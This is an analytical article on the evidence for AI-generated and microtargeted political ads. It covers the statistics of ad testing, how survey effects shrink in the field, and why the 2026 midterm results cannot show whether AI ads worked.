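A campaign that makes many versions of an ad may want to show each voter the one that suits them. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive in 2024, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. They asked 8,587 people about themselves, and GPT-4 used the answers to write tailored messages, each on one of four political issues. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, according to *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed no advantage for tailoring. Margetts said in a University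 of Oxford (2024) release that the result showed how persuasive the model's single best message was.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* presented contrary evidence at the time, from four studies in which ads matched to a reader's personality worked better than ads that were not. Later work has mostly supported Hackenburg and Margetts. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in newer experiments, neither customized messages nor long conversations with a chatbot persuaded people more than a single basic argument did.

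Tailoring does seem to attract clicks. In *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino reports on a commercial study of 21,000 consumers in which personalized AI video ads had higher click rates than still images or generic video. Both results can be true, since an ad that shows a viewer's own town can attract attention without changing the viewer's mind.

These experiments used written messages or product ads, so tailored political video remains largely untested. Translating an ad is different from tailoring it, because a voter who doesn't speak English can't understand the English version.

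### Choosing the best of many ads

A campaign can also make several ads, test them and show everyone the winner. The gain depends on how much the ads' effects differ. If the test is perfect and the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s (a measure of spread), the best of 2 ads beats the average ad by 0.56s on average, the best of 10 by 1.54s and the best of 100 by 2.51s. The next 90 ads add less than the first 10 because each new ad is less likely than the last to beat the current leader.

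The best evidence on this question comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 146 experiments that campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents. In each experiment, people watched either a campaign's ad or an unrelated public service announcement. Most experiments then measured how likely respondents were to vote for the candidate, while some measured only how favorably they saw the candidate. The archive includes every eligible test, so campaigns couldn't leave out unfavorable results.

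The table shows the calculation for the results on vote choice. All numbers are percentage points of support measured right after viewing, and the last three columns show the gain over an average ad.

| Races | Average effect of an ad | s | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 2.19 | 3.56 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
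| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The spread in the middle row is the least certain, with a 95 percent interval from zero to 0.85. If the spread were zero, all the ads would be equally good and testing them would waste money.

Real tests have errors, and the ad that comes first may only have been lucky. If e is the typical error in the estimate for one ad, and c is the multiplier for a perfect test (0.56, 1.54 or 2.51), the expected gain falls to:

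c × s² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose a campaign pays for 3,500 respondents, or $8,750 at the $2.50 each that Hewitt and colleagues assume, that s is 0.47, and that individual answers vary by about 30 points on a 100-point scale after adjusting for party. With ten ads, each gets 350 respondents and e is 1.6, so the expected gain is 0.20 points instead of 0.72. Five ads would give about the same gain, 0.21. With a hundred ads, each gets only 35 respondents and the gain drops to 0.11. Making more ads without paying for more testing can therefore lead a campaign to choose a less persuasive ad.

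Most AI versions also differ much less than the ads in this archive, which made different arguments for different candidates. If a hundred variations on one master ad had a fifth of the archive's spread, using a perfect test to pick the best would gain only about 0.24 points, less than the 0.27 gained by picking the better of two ads that differ as much as those in the archive.

AI helps more if it lets a campaign try different ideas. Hewitt and colleagues assume that an ad costs $15,000 to make, so ten cost $150,000. At the Kalshi commercial's price of $2,000, ten would cost $20,000, leaving a campaign with a $1 million media budget another $130,000 to spend. Many campaigns already test their ads. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says the company ran tests in 2025 for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts, although Swayable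 sells these tests.

Campaigns can't easily predict which ads will work best without testing them. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the ads on tone, emotion, type of messenger and other features, and almost none of these consistently predicted success from one election to the next. That is a reason to doubt consultants' simulated voter panels until they are checked against real voters. High production value was one of the features that didn't consistently help, which is encouraging for campaigns with cheap ads. But all the ads were for Democrats or left-leaning groups, and none were made with generative AI.

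Testing also favors rich campaigns. Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulations that a vote costs $200 without testing, so a campaign with a $1 million media budget would win 5,000 votes and one with $5 million would win 25,000. Testing added 1,581 votes for the smaller campaign and 15,197 for the larger. The larger campaign gained almost ten times as many extra votes with five times the budget because it could test more thoroughly and show the winning ad to more people.

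### From a survey to an election

All these effects shrink outside a survey, where people leave the room, forget the ad and see the opponent's reply. To match the cost per vote that earlier research had found for television ads, Hewitt and colleagues had to divide their survey effects by about 100. An effect of 1.2 points becomes 0.012 points, or 12 votes for every 100,000 viewers. Experts surveyed for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) expected a smaller drop. Their median guess was that an unskippable YouTube ad has 14 percent of its survey effect in the real world.

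Even the lower estimate may be too high for some kinds of campaigning. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman) reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections almost never persuaded a meaningful number of voters. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) found small effects across 59 experiments, regardless of the message or sender. If the average ad has so little effect, replacing it with an AI-made one can't change much in either direction.

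Surveys may also lead campaigns to the wrong ad, because choosing ads this way assumes that the ad that changes the most opinions also changes the most votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people. The chatbots changed opinions and got people to sign real petitions and donate money, but their effects on opinions did not correlate with their effects on behavior. This result may not apply to campaign ads, because conversations differ from 30-second ads and a vote is closer to an opinion than a donation is. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research with more reassuring results, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption for large numbers of campaign ads.

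### The November 2026 results

After the election, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans had suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. These results show that candidates could overcome AI attacks, but not that the ads failed to sway anyone, because Talarico might have won by more without them.

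Party is the biggest obstacle to judging AI-made ads by comparing winners with losers. Deck reported that Republicans sponsored the great majority of these ads, so a bad year for Republicans would make the ads look ineffective. If the national mood set Republican candidates back four points and AI-made ads gained them half a point, the candidates with those ads would still do 3.5 points worse than in a neutral year, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the drop to the ads.

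Comparing only Republicans would remove that problem but leave others. Sponsors spend most on close races and on opponents they fear, so Talarico may have attracted so many deepfakes because he was a strong candidate. Campaigns that use AI may also have more money or better staff. Since AI-made ads accounted for only about 2 percent of ad spending, any effect they had would be hard to separate from the effect of the other 98 percent.

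*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) has the kind of data needed for a better comparison. It covers 12,977 US campaigns from 2023 to 2025 and records each candidate's party, funding, incumbency and result, along with the partisan lean of the district. But its data come from websites, emails and social media posts instead of aired ads, and they end before the midterms. Such correlations can also be misleading. In states that regulate AI content, candidates for federal office used modestly less of it, while state and municipal candidates did not. Many of these laws don't apply to federal races, so something else about those states or candidates may explain the difference.

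An experiment could avoid these problems. A campaign could film one ad, make another from the same script with AI, and have streaming services show each to a random half of households. But if the ads' effects on the vote differed by a tenth of a percentage point, the experiment would need 4 million voters per group, according to the rule used for click tests. The total of 8 million is about as many people as voted in Texas in 2022. Because ballots are secret, the researchers would have to ask them all how they voted.
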